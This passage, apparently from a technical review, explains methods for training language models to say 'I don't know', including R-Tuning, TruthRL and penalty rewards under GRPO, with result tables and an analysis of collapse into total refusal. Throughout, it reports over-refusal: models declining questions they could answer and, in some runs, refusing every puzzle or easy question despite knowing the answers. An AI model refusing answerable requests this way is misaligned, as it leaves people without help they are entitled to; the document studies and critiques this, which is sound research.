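Yang and colleagues compared this simple cut-off with two finer schemes. One kept the cut-off but began each known answer with a statement of confidence, based on how many of the ten samples were right. The other made a separate training example from every sample, so a question answered correctly seven times out of ten contributed those seven answers and three refusals.

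They trained Llama 2 13B Chat on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and measured two kinds of refusal. The first column below gives the share of questions the model refused, among those it could not answer correctly before or after training. The second gives the share of previously correct answers that turned into refusals, which directly measures over-refusal. Accuracy was 73.7% before training.

| Method | Refused when it couldn't answer | Refused when it used to be right | Accuracy |
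|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0% | 0% | 71.5% |
| Instruction only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Simple cut-off | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Cut-off with confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One record per sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

With all three schemes, the model refused more of the questions it couldn't answer than it did with a plain instruction, and with two of them it also refused fewer of the questions it could answer. The finer schemes also worked better on new material. On 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have known, the model trained with the simple cut-off refused only 34% of the questions it failed to answer, while the one trained with one record per sample refused 86%. GPT-4 rated this second model's replies on general tasks such as summarising and creative writing 8.56 out of 10, against 8.62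 before training, so the refusals did little harm there.

### Which answers to keep

The known half of the data needs as much care as the refusals. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. They found that a straight line described its accuracy on new questions well:

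accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*.

Here *k* and *u* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact harmed the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. The harm also reached unrelated subjects, so training on the locations of unfamiliar places could cause errors about who founded a company. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites the possible reason that after a model learns new facts, it becomes more likely to produce the new answers even where they are irrelevant.

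The damage came late in training, since the model learned the known facts first. Developers can avoid much of it by stopping training early or leaving out the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know" in a training set where half the facts were known and half unknown.

With the correct answers in place, accuracy was 43.0% when training stopped at the best point and 38.8% when it ran to the end. With the refusals, the model answered 58.7% of the questions at the best point and 55.6% at the end. It got 61.8% of those right in both cases, so the refusals prevented the usual decline in accuracy. Across all questions, though, right answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3% at the best point, while wrong ones fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. These results come from only one model, so the exact figures may not apply to others.

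Facts that the model always gets right may not be the best choice for the known half. Training only on those gave an accuracy of 40.5%, while training on facts that the model got right with some prompts and wrong with others gave 43.6%. The improvement came mostly from test questions of the same uncertain kind, where accuracy rose from 60.1% to 69.9%. Cheng's rule assigns refusals to most questions like these, so it probably throws away some of the most useful examples.

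These findings suggest training on answers that are both correct and familiar to the model, but in the experiments in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), familiarity mattered more than correctness. The paper studies longer writing, such as biographies and plot summaries. It compares training on Wikipedia text with training on a model's own text, after removing doubtful claims with one of two filters. One filter checks each claim against Wikipedia. The other uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether a claim is true. If the filter removes every claim, the training response becomes a refusal.

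The table shows the results for biographies written by Mistral 7B, a small open model. The middle column gives the number of separate claims in each reply that was not a refusal.

| Training text | Claims that Wikipedia supports | Claims per reply | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered by the probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
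| Model's own text, cut at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text, checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text, filtered by the probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The text filtered by the probe produced a more accurate model than the text checked against Wikipedia, even though it contained more false claims. A plausible reason is that the probe removes claims the model has low confidence in, even if they are true. Training on such claims may teach the model to state things it is unsure of.

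This does not justify training on false claims. The researchers trained the probe on claims checked against Wikipedia, so correctness still indirectly affected which claims were kept. The probe also tended to keep vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. On plot summaries by Llama 2 7B, the two filters did almost equally well (59.2% and 59.1%).

Much of the improvement also came from writing less. Cutting claims at random raised the share of supported claims from 30% to 53%, almost as much as training on Wikipedia did. The best method reduced the number of supported claims in a typical biography from about 19 to about 8.

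For short questions, the practical lesson is to use the model's own correct answers in the known half, as Cheng's and Yang's teams did. The study also warns that if a model knows less about people of one gender or race, this training may teach it to refuse requests for their biographies more often.

### Over-refusal in a later test

R-Tuning became a common baseline for later methods. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) uses it because it was already widely used. By then the name usually meant the variant with refusals, no longer the one that adds "I am unsure".

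Wei and colleagues used that variant, with labels from their 256-sample rule, as a baseline for their reinforcement learning method, TruthRL. They trained two small models on questions from CRAG, a general factual benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. The averages below are for closed-book answers, which the models gave without documents or search. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The last two columns are calculated from the other figures.

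| Model and training | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting only | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary fine-tuning | 78.7% | 21.3% | 0% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, R-Tuning | 11.3% | 9.8% | 78.9% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting only | 53.1% | 32.1% | 14.8% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 75.2% | 24.8% | 0% | 75% |
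| Llama-3.1-8B, R-Tuning | 33.5% | 19.9% | 46.6% | 63% |

After ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, both models hallucinated more and never abstained. R-Tuning sharply reduced the hallucination rate, but it also reduced Qwen's correct answers by more than half and Llama's by more than a third. Wei and colleagues write that methods of this kind lower accuracy little or not at all. That claim fits their tests with retrieved documents, but not these closed-book tests.

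Llama answered fewer questions with R-Tuning than with prompting, but its risk hardly changed, meaning that the answers it still gave were no more reliable. The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains on the answers alone, helps explain why. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Llama's accuracy by 7.3 points. Adding refusals lowered it by another 4.9 points but prevented 42 wrong answers per 100 questions. The refusals were therefore fairly well targeted, but they mostly made up for the damage done by training on the answers. For Qwen, nearly all of the lost accuracy came from the refusals.

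If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, R-Tuning raised Qwen's score from −38.7 to −1.5 and Llama's from −20.9 to −13.6. Both scores were still below zero, which is what each model would have scored by refusing every question.

Over-refusal was worse on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Qwen answered 36% of the questions on CRAG, which it was trained on, but only 3.5% on MuSiQue, which requires several steps of reasoning. MuSiQue is also much harder, so much of the additional refusal was justified. But its accuracy there fell from 7.9% to 1.4%, so Qwen also refused most of the questions it could have answered correctly.

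The most extreme result came from GSM8K, a set of school math problems. With prompting alone, the model solved 83.0% of them. After R-Tuning, it abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%.

Over-refusal explains only part of that collapse. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same factual questions cut the score to 16.3% without causing any abstentions. Both methods train the model to give the answer directly, so it probably stopped working through problems first. Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on its own reasoning, choosing examples that ended in the right answer or, for unknown questions, in "I don't know". That version still solved 79.5% of the problems. But on the factual questions, this method lowered Qwen's hallucination rate only to 48.4% and raised Llama's slightly, to 56.8%.

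The remaining refusals on GSM8K may occur because the model learned to refuse whenever it couldn't recall an answer. A model can recall who was president, but it has to calculate how many apples are left in a basket, so this habit would make it refuse arithmetic problems that it could solve step by step.

The number of refusals in the data matters too. As Cheng and colleagues raised their cut-off, more of the training questions got refusals, and the model refused more test questions and answered fewer correctly. They recovered much of the loss with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The pairs favoured right answers over refusals for known questions, and refusals over wrong answers for unknown ones. Right answers rose from 28.6% to 39.3%, although refusals of questions labelled unknown fell from 46.2% to 38.6%. With fine-tuning alone,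 using a larger model also reduced wrong refusals, from 19.2% of the questions for Llama 2 7B to 10.8% for the 70B model.

They also trained a version with the cut-off written into each prompt. Developers could then make the model more or less cautious by changing the cut-off, without retraining it.

### Labels that go out of date

Zhang's ParaRel results suggest that labels can quickly become outdated as training changes the model. Before any fine-tuning, LLaMA-13B got 41.5% of the test questions right. After training with refusals based on what it already knew, it answered 44.0% of them. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same training questions raised its accuracy to 66.5%. Training with refusals had apparently taught the model to decline many questions that it could have answered after ordinary fine-tuning.

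Better guessing may explain some of that rise, since a question about someone's native language has only a few likely answers. The untrained model may also have stored some answers but failed to give them in the expected form. Either way, its early failures did not reliably predict what it could do after training. Cheng's and Yang's teams partly avoided this problem by questioning chat models, which had already been trained to answer questions.

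Cheng and colleagues tested a more extreme mismatch by training Llama 2 7B on labels from two other models of the same size. It answered 28.6% of the questions correctly when trained on its own labels, 18.4% with labels from Mistral 7B, and 8.9% with labels from Baichuan2 7B, a Chinese model. Wrong refusals rose from 19.2% with its own labels to 27.7% with Mistral's and 36.4% with Baichuan2's. The other models' training sets also contained more refusals, which accounts for part of the difference, but the results are still a reason not to reuse one model's "I don't know" data for its successor.

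Even if developers question the model again after each stage of training, the new labels start to go out of date as soon as training resumes. Reinforcement learning can avoid fixed labels because it scores the answers the model gives during training.

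## Rewarding "I don't know" in reinforcement learning

Suppose a model in training gets the lighthouse question again. A grader compares its new responses with the correct answer, so the developers need an answer key but not a label for whether the model knows the answer. If the model has learned Oswin Tarrant's name by then, many of its answers will be right and earn the highest reward. If it hasn't, most will be wrong, and "I don't know" will score better.

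*TruthRL*, the method that Wei and colleagues compared with R-Tuning, is the simplest version of this idea. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1, so the answer threshold is 0.5. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and reply "I don't know" if it is uncertain.

### Comparing responses to the same question

Wei and colleagues trained with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an algorithm that samples a group of responses to one question and compares them with each other. Each response gets an advantage:

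advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes the tokens in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To limit these changes, the training objective gives no added benefit for moving a token's probability more than about 20% in one update, and it includes a small penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

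For example, a group of four responses to "Who designed the lighthouse at Harrow Point?" might contain one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. If these score 1, 0 and −1 respectively, the group's mean reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.83. The last two columns show the results when the abstention scores −1, as it does under an ordinary two-valued reward for right and wrong answers.

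| Response | Reward (three values) | Advantage | Reward (two values) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oswin Tarrant | 1 | 1.51 | 1 | 1.73 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0.30 | −1 | −0.58 |
| Robert Stevenson | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |
| James Douglass | −1 | −0.90 | −1 | −0.58 |

The two-valued reward discourages the abstention exactly as much as it discourages naming the wrong engineer. If the model had named a third wrong engineer instead of Tarrant, all four responses would score −1, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. So an abstention never gets a positive advantage under the two-valued reward, however hard the question is. In Wei and colleagues' training run, abstentions quickly fell to nearly zero.

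With three reward values, the abstention in the same group without a right answer gets an advantage of 1.73. An abstention gets a positive advantage whenever the wrong answers in its group outnumber the right ones. In a group with two right answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the abstention's advantage is −0.30.

Wei and colleagues say that any group with an abstention and at least one right answer discourages abstention. The table shows exceptions, but the claim seems to hold on balance, since abstentions became rarer in such groups as training went on. They became more common in groups where every attempt was wrong.

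### Results without documents

The table gives closed-book averages for the same two models and four question sets as in the R-Tuning comparison. The score is again the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompting only | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% | −38.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% | −42.0 |
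| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompting only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 62% | −20.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 63% | −26.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 40% | 10.5 |

With the three-valued reward, Llama gave about 1 fewer right answer and about 33 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than with prompting. Qwen gave 4 fewer right answers and 48 fewer wrong ones. The two-valued reward is arguably a fairer comparison, because it also involves reinforcement learning on the same questions. Llama gave about 6 fewer right answers and 43 fewer wrong ones with the three-valued reward than with the two-valued one.

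R-Tuning is also a good comparison, because it left Llama with almost the same coverage as reinforcement learning did (53% against 51%). But the R-Tuning model gave only 19.9 right answers per 100 questions, while the model trained by reinforcement learning gave 31.0.

Both models are still unreliable. About two in five of the answers they gave were wrong. On MuSiQue, the set of multi-step questions, both scored below zero and would have scored higher by refusing every question.

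Wei and colleagues also tested the models, with retrieved documents supplied, on the hardest CRAG questions, which almost no method answered correctly. Llama trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 84.5% of the questions and got the other 15.5% wrong, while the versions trained with ordinary fine-tuning or the two-valued reward were wrong nearly every time. The model was cautious where it needed to be, but this test can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refused every question would have done even better.

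GSM8K, the set of school math problems, is a better test for that because its problems contain all the information needed to solve them. The trained model solved 84.6%, slightly more than with prompting alone, and avoided the collapse that R-Tuning had caused. It got 12.7% wrong and abstained on 2.7%, compared with 16.3% and 0.7% for prompting. The model probably kept its ability to work through problems because reinforcement learning strengthens responses that the model wrote itself, including the reasoning.

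### Whether prior questioning still helps

A fixed list of unknown questions is unnecessary when training uses fresh answers. Wei and colleagues tried adding the list from the 256-sample rule, using Llama with retrieved documents supplied. They gave 1 point for abstaining on a listed question and took away 1 point for any other response to it. The average score fell slightly, from 25.6 to 23.2, but adding the same labels to the two-valued reward raised the score from 4.5 to 11.7.

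The formula for the advantage explains both results. If a group has one abstention and three wrong answers to a question on the list, the labels change the rewards from 0, −1, −1 and −1 to 1, −1, −1 and −1. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are 1.73 for the abstention and −0.58 for each wrong answer in both cases. With the three-valued reward, the labels therefore matter only when the model correctly answers a question on the list, and then they penalize the correct answer. With the two-valued reward, the labels help because nothing else encourages abstention.

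Another experiment with retrieved documents supports the same conclusion. Llama scored an average of −10.1 after direct preference optimisation with a fixed set of response pairs, compared with −16.4 with prompting alone. Building new pairs after each round of training raised the score to 12.6 by the third round, but it dropped to −2.0 in the fourth. GRPO, which samples new responses throughout training, reached 25.6.

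GRPO questions the model repeatedly by sampling a group of answers to the same question, and Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, try to make more use of those answers. They keep the three-valued reward but add 1 − 2*q* to the advantage of each abstention, where *q* is the share of attempted answers in the group that are right. In the lighthouse group, one attempt in three is right, so the abstention's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63.

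Pan and colleagues adjust the advantage because changing the reward would also change the advantages of the other responses. If the abstention in that group received a third of a point instead of 0, the mean reward would rise and the advantage of the right answer would fall from 1.51 to 1.35. When they tried changing the reward, average accuracy fell by 0.76 percentage points.

The evidence that TIAR works is weak. Training used 656 CRAG questions, and testing used AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones a model should decline. The main measure, F1, combines the share of the model's abstentions that were justified with the share of questions it should have declined that it did decline. TIAR beat the plain three-valued reward on 17 of 31 datasets. If the two methods were equally good and the datasets independent, TIAR would do at least this well about 36% of the time.

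They also trained each version only once. One might expect the benefit to be small, because 1 − 2*q* in the formula is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. The plain reward already encourages abstention in those groups, so TIAR mostly strengthens that incentive.

Some newer work goes back to questioning the model beforehand. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains search agents, estimates the model's chance of answering each question correctly and bases the reward for abstaining on that estimate.

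### Choosing how cautious to be

In theory, the reward for abstaining controls how sure a model must be before it answers. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns *r*, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 therefore correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Wei and colleagues trained a model with each of these rewards. They don't state the setting, but the result for a reward of 0 is identical to Llama's score on CRAG with retrieved documents. The last three columns of the table give the models' scores when an abstention is worth −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points.

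| Reward for abstaining in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at −0.5 | Score at 0 | Score at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 23.1 | 30.8 | 38.5 |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 25.2 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| 0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 17.9 | 34.7 | 51.6 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of 0 for abstaining gives the best balance, but their main score also counts an abstention as 0, which favours that choice. If an abstention is worth half a point, the model trained with 0.5 comes out ahead. The case against −0.5 is stronger, because the model trained with it loses to the one trained with 0 even when abstentions are scored at −0.5.

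In a later replication, the reward for abstaining gave poor control over coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, retrained the method with the same three rewards and tested three models closed-book on three question sets. Coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38% to 46% as the reward for abstaining increased from −0.5 to 0.5, the opposite of the intended effect.

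In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found much larger effects on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. They trained two small models, IBM's Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B, with four different rewards.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
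| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

The test set has only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a move from 0% to 100% is too large to be noise. Granite got fewer than half of these questions right before training. If it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, refusing every question is the best policy when abstaining earns 0.3 points. Qwen got more right and kept answering. The same reward can make one model sensibly cautious and another useless, so developers have to measure coverage after training rather than infer it from the reward.

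### Raising the penalty for errors

Developers can also leave the score for abstaining at 0 and change the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, call this Reinforced Hesitation. They first tried putting the penalty in the prompt for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even with a penalty of 100 points, the models almost never abstained on GSM8K, and none abstained on a set of 1,273 medical questions. But on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% without a penalty to 21% with the largest one.

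They then trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. Penalties of 1, 2 and 5 cut wrong answers to a few percent or less. The models trained with these penalties abstained on roughly 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones, although the puzzles weren't labeled by difficulty.

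With a penalty of 10, the model was refusing 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, although it had not lost the ability to solve them. By step 300, this had fallen to 10%. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up refusing every puzzle, a failure that the next section explains.

The effect was more gradual when they trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. For a penalty of *L*, the threshold is again *L*/(1 + *L*).

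| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 11% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 7% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 7% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 6% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 4% |

Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 1 prevented 5 wrong answers per 100 problems and lost about 1 right one. Raising it from 5 to 10 prevented between 2 and 3 wrong answers and lost 19 right ones, or nearly eight right answers for each error avoided. That is still worthwhile if an error is ten times as bad as a right answer is good, but it wouldn't be for most everyday questions.

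Mohamadi and colleagues also scored each model under all five penalties. The model trained with the matching penalty scored highest under three of them, and a model trained with a similar penalty scored highest under the other two. They used the same problems to choose which version of each model to keep and to report results, so the scores may be slightly inflated.

Training five models to get five levels of caution is expensive, so the researchers tried to train one model that would adjust to a penalty stated in the prompt. They drew the penalty at random for each training problem. The model's abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points between the lowest penalty and the highest, compared with 34 points for the separate models. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. The model trained on varying penalties seems to have learned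 mainly to behave as if the penalty were always about average.

Separate models do have the advantage that they can be used in sequence, which Mohamadi and colleagues call cascading. The most cautious model gets each problem first. If it abstains, the problem goes to the next most cautious model, and so on. On MATH, this gave 90.0% right answers with an average of 1.58 queries per problem. Sampling the unpenalised model 16 times and taking the most common answer gave 91.1%.

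The cascade saves a lot of computation, but it got 10.0% of the problems wrong, almost as many as the unpenalised model alone. Removing that model from the end of the chain lowered the share of wrong answers to 6.9%, with 88.5% right.

Asking one model again after it abstains has a similar effect. When the model with a penalty of 1 was given up to 64 attempts at the logic puzzles, its right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, its abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and its wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. The model could correctly answer most of the puzzles it had first abstained on, but a system that keeps asking until it gets an answer loses some of the protection against wrong answers that the training provided.

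### When the model never tries abstaining

GRPO can only reward responses that appear in the group it samples. Wei and colleagues started from models that already abstained on about 15% of questions when the prompt allowed it, so there were abstentions to reinforce. The Granite model that Jha and colleagues used abstained on only 0.03% of open-ended MATH problems. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it answered 66% of the problems correctly and 34% incorrectly, and never abstained.

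They tried to fix this by first fine-tuning the model on data in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. After reinforcement learning, the model got 35% of problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. This looks good compared with the original model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong, and that is the comparison Jha and colleagues make. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, however, the model gave 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems and only 8 fewer wrong ones. The reward for abstaining was also lower in this run (−0.5), so the comparison is not exact.

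Training the model to refuse questions it had got wrong, as R-Tuning does, gave a worse result, with 21% right, 34% wrong and 44% abstentions. Jha and colleagues suspect that this data contained too many refusals, about 60%, and that reinforcement learning could not correct this. They suggest using 20% to 30% instead. This first stage needs only as many refusals as it takes to make abstention common enough for GRPO to reinforce.

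### Explaining what is missing

A bare "I don't know" is not much help when the question itself is faulty. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a problem that asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A useful response would decline to give a number and point out that *y* is undefined.

The reward depends on whether the question has an answer. A small language model checks the explanation against a reference. Every response can earn 1 extra point for using the right format.

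| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | 0.3 |
| "I don't know" with a correct explanation | −1 | 1 |

They started with Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples of good answers and good refusals, and then trained it with GRPO on a mixture with about 30% unanswerable questions. On their own test, the model declined 68.1% of unanswerable questions, up from 9.4%, and both declined and explained correctly 55.1% of them, up from 0.6%. Refusals of answerable questions rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%, while accuracy on those questions rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. The model also declined more unanswerable questions on two tests it had not trained for, 40% instead of 30% on one and 91% instead of 82% on the other.

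The penalty for refusing answerable questions was essential, because without it the model refused 36.2% of them. The extra reward for a good explanation mattered less than one might expect, since a version without it still explained 50.2% of the unanswerable questions correctly. Most of that skill came from the fine-tuning examples, as the figure was 8.5% when Liang and colleagues skipped the fine-tuning.

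Some of the improvement was possible without training. Putting five worked examples in the original model's prompt, only one of them unanswerable, raised refusals of unanswerable questions to 59.2% and correct explanations to 44.4%. Including unanswerable questions in the training also reduced accuracy on answerable ones, which the comparison with the original model doesn't show. A version trained without unanswerable questions got 67.5% of the answerable ones right, about 10 points more than the full method, but it almost never declined to answer.

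Abstain-R1 solves a different problem from TruthRL. Its labels describe the question, not the model, so they stay valid as the model learns. But on an answerable question, a wrong guess scores one point more than "I don't know". The question about the lighthouse at Harrow Point has an answer, so a model that had never heard of Oswin Tarrant would still score higher by guessing Robert Stevenson than by saying "I don't know".

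## How penalties for errors can lead to refusing everything

Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on logic puzzles with a penalty of 20 points for each wrong answer, and it ended up refusing every puzzle. A penalty that high justifies some caution, but a model of that size could have done better by answering some puzzles. Refusing them all earns 0 points, while their model trained with a penalty of 10 still averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when graded with a penalty of 20.

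*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. A rational agent would answer exactly when its chance of being right exceeded the answer threshold. But training changes the weights in small steps that each raise the average score a little, rather than choosing the best policy outright. Che and colleagues prove that under certain conditions these steps lead towards refusing everything, including questions the model almost always gets right.

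### The conditions for a collapse

Suppose 80% of the training questions are hard, and the model gets them right 25% of the time. The other 20% are easy, and it gets them right 95% of the time. With a penalty of 4.5, the threshold is 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82, so the model should answer the easy questions and refuse the hard ones. On average, an answer earns 0.725 points on an easy question and loses 3.125 on a hard one.

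| Policy | Average score per question |
|---|---|
| Answer everything | −2.36 |
| Refuse everything | 0 |
| Answer only the easy questions | 0.145 |

One condition for the collapse into refusing everything is that answering every question loses points on average. A model that starts by answering everything gains 2.36 points by refusing every question, and only another 0.145 by then answering the easy ones.

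Collapse also requires the questions to share one decision mechanism. Che and colleagues prove that the model would not collapse if it had a separate willingness to answer each question, because training would lower it for hard questions and raise it for easy ones. In their analysis, the model instead has one general willingness to answer, which a confidence signal can adjust only within limits. Lowering this general willingness quickly stops the losses on hard questions, but it also makes the model refuse easy ones.

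Finally, abstention must be a discrete action that the model takes during training, one that earns 0 and gives no feedback on whether its answer would have been right. In the class of models that Che and colleagues analyse, removing any one of these conditions prevents the collapse.

### Why nothing pulls the model back

Let *a* be the probability that the model answers a question and *m* the average score for answering it, so the expected score is *am*. The network controls *a* through an internal number *v*:

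*a* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).

A small increase in *v* raises *a* by *a*(1 − *a*) times that amount, so the gradient of the reward with respect to *v* is *a*(1 − *a*)*m*.

The penalty for drifting from the starting model, known as a KL penalty or anchor, adds a second push. If *v*₀ is the starting value of *v* and β is the weight of the anchor, the total push is

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

The same factor, *a*(1 − *a*), multiplies both parts. The table shows the effect for an easy question from the example, assuming the model initially answered it 88% of the time and β is 0.01. Both parts push the model towards answering this question.

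| Chance of answering | *a*(1 − *a*) | Push from the reward | Push from the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 0.11 | 0.077 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0072 | 0.0007 |
| 0.001% | 0.00001 | 0.000007 | 0.000001 |

The anchor's pull weakens when the model drifts far away. As the chance of answering falls from 50% to 0.001%, the distance *v* − *v*₀ grows about sevenfold, but the factor in front of it shrinks about 25,000-fold.

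The KL penalty that anchors the model to its starting behavior doesn't do much to discourage total refusal either. For a model that starts by answering 88% of all questions, refusing everything adds a KL penalty of 0.01 × ln(1/0.12), or about 0.02 points per question, but improves the reward by about 2 points. A KL penalty that measured the distance in the opposite direction would be infinite for total refusal, but standard training doesn't use that version.

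A collapse is also easy to miss if a developer watches only the reward, because the average reward improves steadily from about −2 towards 0, with the remaining gap shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/*t* after *t* steps. The model can eventually recover, because the easy questions still push it towards answering, but the push is so weak that recovery may take far longer than a normal training run.

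### How GRPO can erase the penalty

GRPO's division by the standard deviation causes a further problem once answers become rare. Take a group of eight responses with seven abstentions and one wrong answer, which loses *L* points. The mean reward is −*L*/8 and the standard deviation is *L*√7/8, so the wrong answer's advantage is

(−*L* + *L*/8) / (*L*√7/8) = −√7 ≈ −2.65.

The size of the penalty cancels out. A right answer in place of the wrong one would get +2.65, so the model learns as if the penalty were 1, whatever value the developers chose. If they chose 4.5, the chance of being right that justifies answering falls from 82% to 50%. Answering a question that the model gets right 70% of the time loses an average of 0.65 points under the intended rule, yet GRPO pushes the model to answer it.

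While answers are still common in a group, the chosen penalty does matter, and it pushes the model to abstain on the same question. For questions between the two thresholds, the opposing pushes balance when the model answers about once per group, so how often it answers them depends on the group size and not on the penalty.

Che and colleagues confirmed these predictions by exact calculation and with a four-parameter decision layer built on a real model's output, but they did not train a full model with GRPO. A simple fix for this particular problem is to use one of the versions of GRPO that leave out the division by the standard deviation.

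The size of a penalty can also have no effect when a model never abstains, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They score a right answer 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, where *t* is the threshold. If every response in the group is an answer, changing *t* shifts all the rewards by the same amount, and subtracting the mean removes the shift. With scores of 1 and −*L*, a larger *L* widens the gap between right and wrong answers, but GRPO removes that effect too when it divides by the group's standard deviation. One right answer and three wrong ones get advantages of 1.73 and −0.58 whether *L* is 0 or 100.

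### The collapse in trained models

To test the theory on a full language model, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions with a penalty of 4.5 for wrong answers. As in the example above, 80% of the questions were hard (answered correctly 15% to 35% of the time) and 20% were easy (answered correctly at least 90% of the time). The model had to begin each response with one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, which let the researchers read the probability of answering directly. Their training method does not divide by the standard deviation, so GRPO's distortion can't explain the results.

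The researchers tracked 500 easy questions that were not in the training data. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model still knew the answers, since it was right 94% to 97% of the time throughout training when the researchers forced it to answer, sampling 256 responses per question.

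A control run removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the anchor and the same random choices. The median stayed at 1.000 at every check in all three repeats, so the losses on hard questions must have caused the model to stop answering easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the learning signal from the reward was exactly zero on a fixed set of test questions, and the signal from the anchor was almost zero. The reward signal was still strong in the control.

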